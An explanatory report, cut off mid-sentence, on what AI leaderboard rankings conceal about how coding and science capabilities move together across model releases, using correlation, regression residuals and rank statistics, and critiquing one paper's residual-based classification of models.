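# What leaderboard rankings do not show about how AI capabilities move together

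## What leaderboards report and the question they leave open

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on one or more tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes one called the Intelligence Index. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, 5 points more than its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, whose score of 57 appears in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.

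The individual results were less even than these totals. GPT-6.2 Astra was strong in science: it led every other model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research work done at a computer terminal, and only Fable 5.2 beat it on CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions. It also came second to Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge, although it guessed 59% of the time when it did not know an answer. But it only matched the model it replaced on the Coding Agent Index, a separate Artificial Analysis score for coding work. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its own predecessor, mainly because it left out key facts more often on one of the component tests.

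So most of the 5 points probably came from outside coding, though the Coding Agent Index and the coding part of the Intelligence Index use different tests and need not agree. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis run a second leaderboard, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in eleven fields from chip design to law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 2026), they ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. The two leaderboards put different models first, but both show Astra to be weak at coding.

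OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, meanwhile, lists better coding among the improvements, along with lower cost and fewer words of output per task. This doesn't flatly contradict the finding of no improvement in coding, because a model can solve the same share of coding tasks as before at lower cost, and Artificial Analysis did find both new models among the best value for money on its coding index. But both claims were circulating within days of the release, and readers could not tell from the model's rank which to believe.

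### What goes into a combined score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used for comparing AI models. Some leaderboards rank models on a single benchmark. Others, like the Intelligence Index, use a combined index, which turns scores on several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed nine benchmarks and their weights when it introduced version 5 of the index in October. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the total.

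In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Other models have since overtaken both.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software well enough that its maintainer would accept the change | 15% | 46% | 42% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research workflows | 15% | 59% | 63% |
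| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics questions | 10% | 61% | 72% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 very hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% | 68% | 64% |

GPT-6 Astra's physics score comes from its "high" effort setting, and the other scores come from the "max" setting. Opus 5.5 was 4 points better at coding on FrontierCode, and GPT-6 Astra was 4 points better at research workflows. The two benchmarks have equal weight, so these differences cancel in the total. A single benchmark's score can also hide differences between types of question. On HLE-Diamond, both models got 78% of the reasoning questions right, and all of Opus 5.5's lead came from the knowledge questions, where it scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

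An index can also hide the best result on a single test. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 points in October, 12 behind the leader, but it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding benchmarks in the index. Six models led at least one of the nine tests.

The gap between models also depends on which tests the index includes. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 with version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download and run it) grew from 3 points to 12. It was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new to the index. Each row in the table also represents a model at just one setting. Opus 5.5 scored 58 with no limit on computation per task and 35 at its lowest setting, which cost a tenth as much.

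A combined index is still useful to someone who wants a single number, though any such number depends on some weighting. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a more elaborate example, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI fits to thirty-nine benchmarks and discusses in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. But no total can show whether a model's strengths rose together or one rose while another stood still. Seeing that requires comparing two scores from the same model and knowing how those scores usually relate in other models.

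### Two benchmarks and the line between them

The pair that comes up most in what follows is SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond.

SWE-bench Verified tests how well a model fixes real software bugs. The model receives the code of an open-source program and a written report of a bug, and has to change the code to fix the bug and pass the program's automated tests. The score is the percentage of 500 such tasks that the model solves.

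GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are hard to answer with a web search. A model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields about 25%.

Neither benchmark is among the field's leading tests any longer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond under "legacy evaluations". But for years developers published both scores with most of their new models, so readers can compare the two across many releases.

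Suppose five models, A to E, have the invented scores below. The plot shows each model as a letter, with its coding score on the horizontal axis and its science score on the vertical axis. The crosses mark a straight line, which also runs through C.

```
GPQA Diamond (%)

 85 |                          D
 80 |                                  x
 75 |                          x       E
 70 |                  C
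 65 |  A       x
 60 |  x
 55 |          B
    +-------------------------------------
       40      50      60      70      80

                   SWE-bench Verified (%)
```

Models further to the right also tend to be higher up. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 (all the points lie on a falling straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (all the points lie on a rising straight line). To calculate it, we subtract the average score on each benchmark from each model's score, then multiply the model's two differences. Here the average coding score is 60 and the average science score is 70, so model D, with scores of 70 and 85, contributes 10 × 15 = 150. The products for the five models add up to 500. The largest sum possible with the same spread of scores on each benchmark is 707, so the correlation is 500 / 707, or about 0.71.

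The straight line is what this report calls the population trend: the line that best predicts scores on one benchmark from scores on another across many models. "Best" has an exact meaning. Of all possible straight lines, this one makes the squared vertical distances between the models and the line add up to the smallest total. For the five invented models it is

science score = 0.5 × coding score + 40.

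On this trend, a model that scores 10 points higher than another in coding will score about 5 points higher in science. The trend describes how scores differ between models. It does not show that learning to code makes a model better at science, since something else, such as more computing power in training, could raise both scores.

What remains is the residual, the difference between a model's actual score and the score the trend predicts for it.

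| Model | Coding | Science | Science score the trend predicts | Residual | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 65 | 60 | +5 | 52.5 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 65 | −10 | 52.5 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 65 |
| D | 70 | 85 | 75 | +10 | 77.5 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 80 | −5 | 77.5 |

D and E tie for first place on the average, the simplest combined index, but their residuals differ by 15 points. D is much better at science than expected from its coding, and E is somewhat worse.

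E's residual of −5 means that a typical model with E's coding score, in this group of five, would have scored 5 points higher on the science questions. It doesn't mean that E is bad at science, since only D scored higher. A different group of models would shift the line and change every residual. Part of any residual is also luck, because a model tested twice on the same questions rarely gets exactly the same score.

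### What kind of progress is a release?

A release is one published version of a model, with its date and developer. When a release scores higher than the last, the leaderboard shows how far it climbed. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, asks a different question: "what kind of progress is this?" There are three answers, which the tools above can distinguish, at least in principle.

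The release may have moved along the shared trend. Suppose model C scores 60 in coding and 70 in science, and its successor scores 70 and 75. Both scores have risen in the proportion that is usual among models, so the residual is still zero. The successor looks like a generally more capable version of model C.

The successor may instead have specialised, meaning that it is stronger in one skill, relative to its other skills, than is usual among models. If it scores 75 in coding and 70 in science, all of the improvement is in coding, and the residual falls from 0 to −7.5. Its science score is the same as C's, so a model can specialise without getting worse at anything. Its average is 72.5, the same as that of the successor that moved along the trend, so a leaderboard based on the average would show a gain of 7.5 points for both.

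The last possibility is that the gain came on a saturated test, one where the best models' scores are too close to separate them. If all the leading models get between 93% and 95% on GPQA Diamond, a release that goes from 94% to 95% may take first place by answering two more questions out of 198. Artificial Analysis dealt with this problem in the hard subset of CritPt by starting from 70 physics questions and removing 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Saturation also makes the other two possibilities harder to tell apart. A model that keeps improving at coding while its science score is stuck near the maximum will fall below the trend and look like a coding specialist, whether or not it also improved at science.

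A real release can combine specialisation with movement along a trend. GPT-6.2 Astra looks more like specialisation, because it ranks first on research workflows while its coding score is flat. But checking this requires knowing how much a model's coding score usually rises when its science score rises by as much as this one's did, and the ranking does not include that figure. Without it, readers cannot tell how unusual it is for a model to be strong in science and flat in coding.

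The answer matters to anyone who has to act on a ranking. A company that buys a model for programming benefits little from 5 extra points in physics, and even an all-round leader may disappoint on the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, including the two at the top of its capability index, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Forecasters can expect a general improvement to show up on other tests, but they cannot assume this of a specialised one. The problem is hardest for people who assess risk, because a generally stronger model may also have become better at dangerous things that nobody has tested yet, and a saturated test will not show that improvement.

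## What a ranking keeps and what it throws away

Anyone with two complete rankings of the same named models can calculate how strongly the rankings are correlated. Amin's claim that leaderboards "do not reveal whether capabilities reinforce or trade off across releases" is therefore too strong if taken literally. But few readers of leaderboards make this calculation. They look at one board at a time, often only at the top. They may see ranks without scores, or an average of several skills, with no indication of who released each model or when.

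### What two rankings contain

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is an ordinary correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores, so it runs from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to +1 (they are identical). If no models tie, a short formula gives it:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

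Five invented models, P to T, each have the same coding rank in two imaginary worlds, but their science ranks differ between the worlds.

| Model | Coding rank | Science rank, world 1 | d² | Science rank, world 2 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |

In world 1 every difference is zero, so ρ = 1. In world 2 the squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 20) / (5 × 24) = 0.

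P leads both boards in both worlds, so a reader who sees only first places cannot tell the worlds apart. In world 2, the other four models rank in opposite orders on coding and science, and the correlation across all five is zero only because P leads both boards. With more models, the correlation can be even lower. With twenty models and the same leader on both boards, ρ can be as low as −0.71.

### Distances, developers and dates

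Even complete rankings leave out how far apart the models are. Among the five invented models A to E plotted earlier, D had the best science score, 85%, and E came second with 75%. If D had scored only 76%, neither ranking would change, and ρ would still be 0.8. But the trend line would shift, and D's residual would shrink from +10 to less than +4. The ranks alone don't show whether D is unusually strong in science for its coding score or just slightly ahead of E.

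The scores of the five best coding models in Amin's data span only 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Ranking the models from 1 to 5 on each benchmark would hide this difference.

A table sorted by score also scatters each developer's releases among everyone else's. Readers can put them back in order if the table lists developers and release dates. Without that information, they cannot check whether a pattern across all models also holds across a single developer's successive releases, where the pattern can be the opposite.

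### What an average hides

As model C's two possible successors showed, models with the same average can have different residuals. How different depends on which skill improved. Suppose a model scores 70 in coding and 80 in science, and the population trend runs through it with a slope of 0.5. Its developer could replace it with any of these three successors:

| Model | Coding | Science | Average | Science score the trend predicts | Residual |
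|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 70 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 0 |
| All-round successor | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 85 | 0 |
| Coding successor | 85 | 80 | 82.5 | 87.5 | −7.5 |
| Science successor | 70 | 95 | 82.5 | 80 | +15 |

The coding and science successors each gained 15 points, all in one skill. Their residuals differ in size because the trend predicts only half a point of science for each point of coding. Moving one point from coding to science leaves the average unchanged but raises the residual by 1.5, because the science score rises by one point and the predicted science score falls by half a point.

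A model's overall score can also rise while its score on one component test falls. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62 on the Coding Agent Index, 7 points more than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra scored 19 points higher than Sol on one of the index's three tests and 8 points higher on another, but 4 points lower on the third, DeepSWE. Someone whose work resembles the tasks in DeepSWE might reasonably have stayed with Sol.

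### The same models in a different order

Ranks can also change while the models stay the same. The simplest cause is a change in the tests or their weights, and Astra's first week is an example. Just after OpenAI released Astra, version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index gave it 61 points, the same as Sol. That put it joint fifth of 202 models, as Seo (2026) reported in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, a Korean news story about the dispute that followed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called the model a generational leap, and critics took the score as a sign that the index was missing something.

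On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of its index, which dropped GPQA Diamond, added tests of office projects and long documents, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. Astra was now second, 4 points above Sol. Within days, Artificial Analysis released version 4.3, with a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and a new test of business software. Astra was then joint first, 6 points above Sol. Sol's score had fallen from 61 to 47 because the index had become harder. Astra led Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for 10% of the index, so that test alone accounted for nearly 2 of the 6 points.

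The changes were reasonable, since Artificial Analysis had been preparing a new version of the index for months and GPQA Diamond no longer separated the best models. Still, depending on the day, a reader could have found Astra tied with Sol, 4 points ahead or 6 points ahead.

Changes like these don't always affect the ranking much. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when new grading models came into use in August, scores rose slightly and the order stayed largely the same. If one model beats another on every test, no choice of weights can reverse their order.

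*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools in long financial tasks, comes close to this case. Its overall score is a plain average of nine measures. A language model judges six of them, so those six make up 67% of the score's weight, although nobody set that figure directly. Giving the six judged measures and the other three equal weight as groups left the same five models at the top. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.974. This is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so only about one pair in 77 switched order.

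Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, found a much bigger effect on HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard with 54 models and ten tests. They ranked the models first by average score and then by worst score. The two rankings were strongly correlated (ρ = 0.89), but their top fives had no models in common, and one model moved 21 places.

Ranking models by their worst score is an extreme choice, though. One of the ten tests scores translations by their overlap with a reference text, which gives even good translations low scores. The best models got only about 0.26 on it, so ranking by worst score is probably close to ranking by translation skill. The result shows how much a ranking depends on the way scores are combined, but it is weaker evidence that the leading models have serious hidden weaknesses.

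#### Luck in the choice of tasks

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, and a different selection would have suited different models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified in *SOTA or Luck?*. They used 173 entries, each a model together with the software that runs it, and two of them tied for first place with 79.2%. The researchers ranked all the entries again 5,000 times, each time on 268 tasks drawn at random from the 500, with repeats allowed.

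The two tied leaders came first in about 30% and 29% of the draws, and the third-place entry in 26%. Each leader could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 6th, and 13 entries were too close to separate. These ranges may be somewhat too wide, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500 and the method does not correct the ranks for the extra noise.

An entry that comes first has probably had some luck as well as skill, an effect known as the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues correct the scores for this, estimating that luck added 0.9 points to the leaders' 79.2%. Seven of the 13 rises in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025 were smaller than that.

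To check their method, they ranked entries on half of a benchmark's tasks and then rescored the winner on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, found that results on SWE-bench and two other leaderboards for AI agents often didn't establish which of two closely ranked agents was better.

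Chance affects the order of models that are close together, separately on each benchmark. Two rankings of near-equal models can therefore correlate weakly even if the underlying skills rise together perfectly.

Averaging scores across benchmarks reduces the effect of chance, but including a small benchmark can undo much of that reduction. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines a leaderboard that gave equal weight to MMLU, with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, with 1,319. It finds that chance affected the average much as it affected GSM8K.

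The current Intelligence Index has a similar imbalance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond and the 40 in the hard subset of CritPt. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so at similar scores, luck in the choice of questions moves the CritPt part of the total about five times as much as the HLE-Diamond part. Artificial Analysis runs each CritPt question five times, which evens out a model's good and bad attempts but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions.

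#### Agreement overall, upheaval at the top

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the reliability of ranks on a much larger scale. They analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face compared open models on six benchmarks. They used the answers to individual questions to estimate each model's strength in the general ability that all six benchmarks share, taking account of its size, type of training and submitter. Then they compared the ranking by this estimate with the published one.

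Overall, the two rankings agreed fairly well. Spearman's ρ was 0.86 and Kendall's τ was 0.66, so the order reversed for about one pair of models in six. But of the roughly forty models in the top 1%, only one was still there in the new ranking, while 64% of the models in the bottom 1% remained there.

Hardy and colleagues see this as evidence that noise has a large influence on the top places. Noise is probably only part of the explanation, because their ranking gives no credit for skill specific to one benchmark. A model that is excellent at following instructions would therefore drop even if its published score was accurate.

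Still, the turnover is surprisingly large. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.86 would leave about half of the top 1% in place. As with HELM Lite, good agreement across the whole list is weak evidence of agreement at the top, the part most people read.

#### Missing scores

A single missing score can matter as much as luck, at least in a short list. If P has no science score in world 2, the four remaining models are in exactly opposite orders, and ρ falls from 0 (no relation) to −1 (a perfect trade-off). In world 1, the same gap leaves ρ at 1.

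Sometimes only part of a score is missing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when safety filters stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering, evaluators could either pass the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or count it as a failure. In Artificial Analysis's tests, about 8% of tasks went to the older model. Leading models were only a few points apart, so the choice of method could easily decide which ranked first.

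Older models may also have no score on a new version of an index. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November because version 5 re-scored only the newest models. The index can't show how much a release improved on its predecessor unless both have scores on the same version.

### Why more columns are not enough

Readers can also look at the separate scores behind a rank or average. Artificial Analysis publishes the score for each test, and Raschka, who writes about machine learning, keeps a gallery of models that shows four category scores beside each total. A table like this solves the problem with averages, because the three successors that tied at 82.5 would have different rows, and anyone could see which one had improved only at coding.

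Hardy and colleagues show that two models can have the same score on every benchmark and still differ in their underlying abilities. They may have answered the same number of questions correctly, but not the same questions. For most readers, though, the bigger difficulty is that a row of scores shows how a model did on each benchmark, but not what pattern of scores to expect.

Mistral Large 4, for example, has a total of 26.0 in Raschka's gallery. It scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. The science score may be low because the science tests are harder, rather than because the model is weak in science, and 13.0 may be normal for a model with that total. The knowledge-work score is also on a different kind of scale, because most of it comes from a rating based on comparisons between models. Artificial Analysis converts that rating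 to a number between 0 and 100.

The other models' rows in the table contain the information needed to settle this. With enough complete rows, a reader could fit a trend and calculate the model's residual in science. This is hard to do by eye with nine tests and a couple of hundred models, and a leaderboard that shows only the scores leaves the calculation to the reader.

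## The shared trend between two benchmarks and departures from it

In May 2026, Amin made this calculation for SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, using the scores of 34 models that ten developers released between 2024 and March 2026. Some of the scores are wrong, but the paper's table is enough to check whether the conclusions follow from the method.

### From a line to a label

Amin first fits the population trend:

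GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4

GPQA and SWE are a model's percentage scores on the two benchmarks. The correlation between them is 0.72, and each extra point in coding goes with about half a point in science. Amin calls the residual h:

h = GPQA − (0.513 × SWE + 46.4)

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 in coding and 91.3 in science. The trend predicts a science score of 0.513 × 80.8 + 46.4 = 87.85, so h, the actual score minus the predicted one, is 3.45. Amin's table lists +3.5, and rounding the prediction to 87.9 first would give +3.4.

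The paper treats GPQA Diamond as a test of reasoning, so Amin labels a model "reasoning-rich" if h is above +5, "coding-rich" if it is below −5, and balanced if it is in between. Amin recommends follow-up tests when h is above +10 or below −10, or when it changes by more than 10 points between consecutive releases from the same developer. Amin treats such a change as a shift of capability from one skill to the other.

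### The published findings

Google's models have an average h of +5.5, and Anthropic's average −6.9. Amin also fits a separate line for each developer, with slopes from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google. An extra point in coding therefore went with an increase in science score five times as large for Google's models as for DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's h fell by 15.9 points over four releases, from V2.5 to V3.2. Amin describes this as a reversal from reasoning-rich to coding-first. V4 Pro came out in April, after Amin had fixed the trend line.

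| DeepSeek release | Coding | Science | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2.5 | 16.8 | 66.2 | +11.2 |
| V3 | 42.0 | 75.9 | +8.0 |
| R1 | 44.6 | 71.5 | +2.2 |
| V3.2 | 74.4 | 79.9 | −4.7 |
| V4 Pro | 80.6 | 90.1 | +2.3 |

The value of h rises and falls across Anthropic's models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has an h of −13.1, while Claude Opus 4.6 has an h of +3.5. Amin counts three departures towards coding, each followed by a recovery within one release.

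GPT-5.4 appears twice, with an h of −1.8 at its standard setting and +6.0 at "xhigh", where it does more computation per question. Amin concludes that computation alone can shift h by 7.8 points without retraining.

Several of these findings look weaker when checked against the table. V3.2's h of −4.7 is within Amin's own balanced range, and DeepSeek's science score rose by 13.7 points between V2.5 and V3.2. Its h fell because its coding score rose by 57.6 points, and the trend predicts a science gain of almost 30 points for that much improvement in coding.

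The Google average of +5.5 leaves out Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has an h of −12.1, but the Google slope of 1.15 includes it. Across all five Google models, the average is +2.0. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash, the slope is 0.57, close to the slope for the whole panel.

Both GPT-5.4 rows have the same coding score, 77.2, so the whole 7.8-point shift comes from their GPQA scores, 84.2 and 92.0. Amin probably used one coding result for both settings. But coding scores can rise with more computation. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a study that made SWE-bench Verified's tests stricter, lists GPT-5.2's original score as 71.8% with high reasoning and 69.0% in a row without that label. If GPT-5.4's coding score also rose by 2.8 points, its predicted science score would rise by 1.4 points and the shift would shrink to 6.4.

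### How unusual is a residual of 5 points?

The typical residual in the panel is 8.2 points (the root mean square, or the square root of the average squared residual), so a cut-off at 5 points is well inside the ordinary scatter around the line. Of the 34 models, 18 are more than 5 points from the trend, and 8 are more than 10 points from it. A bell curve with the same spread would put about as many models beyond each cut-off, so the labels don't pick out a distinct group of specialists.

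The 10-point rule for changes has the same problem. The 34 models form 561 pairs, and in 204 of them (36%) the two models' values of h differ by more than 10 points. A difference that large is not rare, although releases from the same developer may be more alike.

Chance probably explains little of this scatter. For a model with about 90% in science and 77% in coding, the limited number of questions gives h a standard error of a little over 2 points, far less than 8.2. The rest must come from real differences between the models, differences in how developers tested them, and mistakes in the data. An error of 2 points can still put a model on the wrong side of a cut-off. A model whose h would be +3 with unlimited questions has roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring above +5.

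Repeating the tests would reduce this error only slightly. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much of the uncertainty in scores on one coding benchmark came from models giving different answers on each run and how much came from the limited set of problems. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's confidence interval by just 14%, and no model's interval would narrow by more than 23%.

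#### Predicting models the line has not seen

Amin also tested the trend by leaving out one developer at a time, fitting the line to the others and predicting the omitted developer's science scores. Across the four developers with at least three models each, the average error was 9.2 points.

As a baseline for that number, we can ignore the coding scores and guess that each left-out model's science score is the average of the other models' science scores. With Amin's table, this guess is off by 10.5 points on average, so using the coding scores improves the prediction by little more than a point. For DeepSeek, using them makes the prediction worse, with an error of 10.6 points instead of 7.2.

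Amin reports as another success that five models released in April 2026 all fell within the 95% prediction interval. But the interval extends 16.2 points on either side of the line. A model with 80% in coding would fall within it with any science score above about 71%, and no model in the panel with more than 75% in coding scored below 74% in science. It would therefore have been surprising if any of the five had fallen outside the interval.

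A model's residual, h, also depends on the panel used to fit the trend line. An online dashboard, Amin's *The Hidden Alignment Transition in Language Model Scaling* (2026), contains residuals from a smaller panel of 20 models with a correlation of 0.85. They correspond to a trend line with a slope of about 0.79 instead of 0.513. Sonnet 4.6's h barely changes between the two panels, from −13.4 to −13.1. But GPT-4o's h is +2.5 on the dashboard and −9.8 in the paper, although its scores appear to be the same in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro's h drops from +8.9 to +4.9, which changes its classification from reasoning-rich to balanced.

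### Splitting h into causes

Amin divides h into three parts, which are due to pretraining (in which a model learns from a very large body of text), post-training (which adjusts the model's behaviour afterwards) and architecture (the design of the network). According to Amin, pretraining shifts are permanent and post-training shifts are reversible, so a developer who knows which part is largest can decide whether to retrain or wait.

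This would be useful, but Amin assumes the split rather than estimating it. Each release has only one h, which isn't enough to determine three parts. For example, adding 5 points to the pretraining part and subtracting 5 from the post-training part would leave h unchanged. The paper offers no experiment that isolates architecture. Its evidence for the post-training part is GPT-5.4's shift, but both rows describe the same trained model doing different amounts of computation, so the shift involved no post-training.

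Amin relies mostly on duration to identify pretraining's effect, attributing lasting shifts to pretraining and those that soon fade to post-training. The abstract cites DeepSeek's reversal as an example of a permanent shift, but V4 Pro then came out at +2.3, on the other side of the line. Amin interprets this as the start of a post-training oscillation after pretraining had reached a new equilibrium. If the rule can fit either outcome, it doesn't much help a developer decide whether to retrain.

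Amin also reports that pretraining produces a coupling, or tendency for two skills to rise together, of 0.871, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, adds 0.081. The numbers come from Google's Gemma 4 models, and Amin credits them to a companion paper, *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026). That paper covers reasoning and truthfulness in 63 base models, which have had no post-training, so its results can't show how much of a later model's h on coding and science came from each phase.

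### The other regression line

Amin predicts science from coding, but the same 34 pairs of scores can also be used the other way round:

SWE = 64.95 + 1.02 × (GPQA − 79.70)

Here 64.95 and 79.70 are the average coding and science scores. Rearranging Amin's equation to solve for SWE would give a different line, with a slope of 1 / 0.513, or about 1.95. The lines differ because Amin's minimizes the squared errors in science, while this one minimizes the squared errors in coding. Rafalab's textbook chapter *Regression* shows similarly that the best line for predicting sons' heights from their fathers' heights is not the best line for predicting fathers' heights from their sons'.

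Our conclusion about a model can depend on whether the line predicts science from coding or coding from science. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 80.0 in coding and 93.2 in science. Its h in Amin's table is +5.9, meaning its science score is higher than its coding score predicts, so it counts as reasoning-rich. But the line that predicts coding from science gives 78.7, so its coding score is also 1.3 points higher than predicted.

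Ten of the 34 models score higher than expected in both science and coding. Opus 4.6 scores 3.5 points above expectation in science and 4.0 points above in coding. GPT-4o scores below expectation in both.

#### Why both predictions fall short

The explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases that are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on another. This is easiest to see with standardised scores, which give a model's distance from the average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread. On this scale, both lines have a slope equal to the correlation, 0.72, so the best prediction for a model one standard deviation above average on either benchmark is 0.72 standard deviations above average on the other.

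Stark's *The Regression Effect* describes married couples whose IQs have a correlation of 0.7. If a woman has an IQ of 150, the best guess for her husband's is 135. But if a man has an IQ of 135, the best guess for his wife's is about 124, not 150, because most women married to such men have IQs below 150.

The same thing happens with benchmarks. A coding score of 80.0 predicts a science score of 87.4, but a science score of 87.4 predicts a coding score of only 72.8. A very high score on one test usually reflects some luck and some skills that the other test doesn't measure, and neither helps on the other test.

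A model that is strong in both coding and science can therefore look specialised. Let c and s be a model's standardised scores in coding and science. The science residual is positive when s is greater than 0.72c, and the coding residual is positive when c is greater than 0.72s. If a model is above average on both benchmarks, both residuals are positive as long as neither standardised score is more than about 1.38 times the other. This is true of many of the strongest models, so their positive h is only weak evidence that they are specialised in science.

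Regression to the mean also affects comparisons between releases. Stark describes Israeli flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an exceptionally good landing and better after a reprimand for a bad one. The next landing was most likely to be average, whatever the instructor said. Similarly, the release after a developer's lowest h will probably have a higher one, even if the developer has changed nothing. Some of the recovery that Amin sees at Anthropic may be regression to the mean. Sonnet and Opus are also different product lines, with Opus the larger model, so a difference in h between them need not mean that Anthropic's priorities changed.

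### Symmetric measures of specialisation

A simple way to avoid choosing between the two lines is to subtract one standardised score from the other:

difference = (GPQA − 79.70) / 12.12 − (SWE − 64.95) / 17.09

The divisors are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. GPT-5.2 Pro is 1.11 standard deviations above average in science and 0.88 above average in coding, a difference of +0.23. Swapping the benchmarks would change only the sign of this difference.

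| Model | h | Coding score minus prediction from science | Standardised coding | Standardised science | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | +5.9 | +1.3 | 0.88 | 1.11 | +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.5 | +4.0 | 0.93 | 0.96 | +0.03 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +1.8 | +3.8 | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.6 | +8.5 | 0.72 | 0.31 | −0.41 |
| o1 | +10.6 | −22.2 | −1.40 | −0.14 | +1.26 |

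When the correlation is 0.72, the typical difference between a model's scores on the two benchmarks is about 0.74. GPT-5.2 Pro's difference of +0.23 in favor of science is therefore small, and Opus 4.6 is almost perfectly balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leans further towards coding than GPT-5.2 Pro leans towards science, yet under Amin's cut-offs Sonnet counts as balanced and GPT-5.2 Pro as reasoning-rich. Both methods give the same result for o1, an older OpenAI model that was much weaker at coding than at science.

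h is still the right number for some purposes. Someone who knows only a new model's coding score and wants to guess its science score should use Amin's line. But whether a model is more of a scientist or more of a programmer is a different question, and a symmetric measure suits it better.

#### Tilt in psychology

Psychologists call a difference like this "ability tilt". *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives the example of two students taking the SAT, the American college admissions test. One gets 800 in maths and 600 in verbal, and the other gets 500 and 300. Both have a tilt of 200 points towards maths, although the first student scored 300 points higher on each section. Tilt is useful here because it separates relative strengths from overall performance.

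Subtracting raw scores makes more sense for the SAT, whose two parts share a scale, than for SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, where a point can be much harder to gain on one than on the other. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a study of Austrian test-takers, standardises numerical and verbal scores within each group before subtracting. But this makes the average tilt in each group zero by construction. If every AI developer moved towards coding at once, a measure standardised on each year's models would not show the shift.

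Tilt is also easy to overinterpret. Some psychologists have found that people who tilt towards maths do better on other maths tests, and have concluded that these people invested in maths at the expense of verbal skill. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *Still spurious*, show that such correlations need no investment to explain them. For standardised scores X and Y and any third measure Z,

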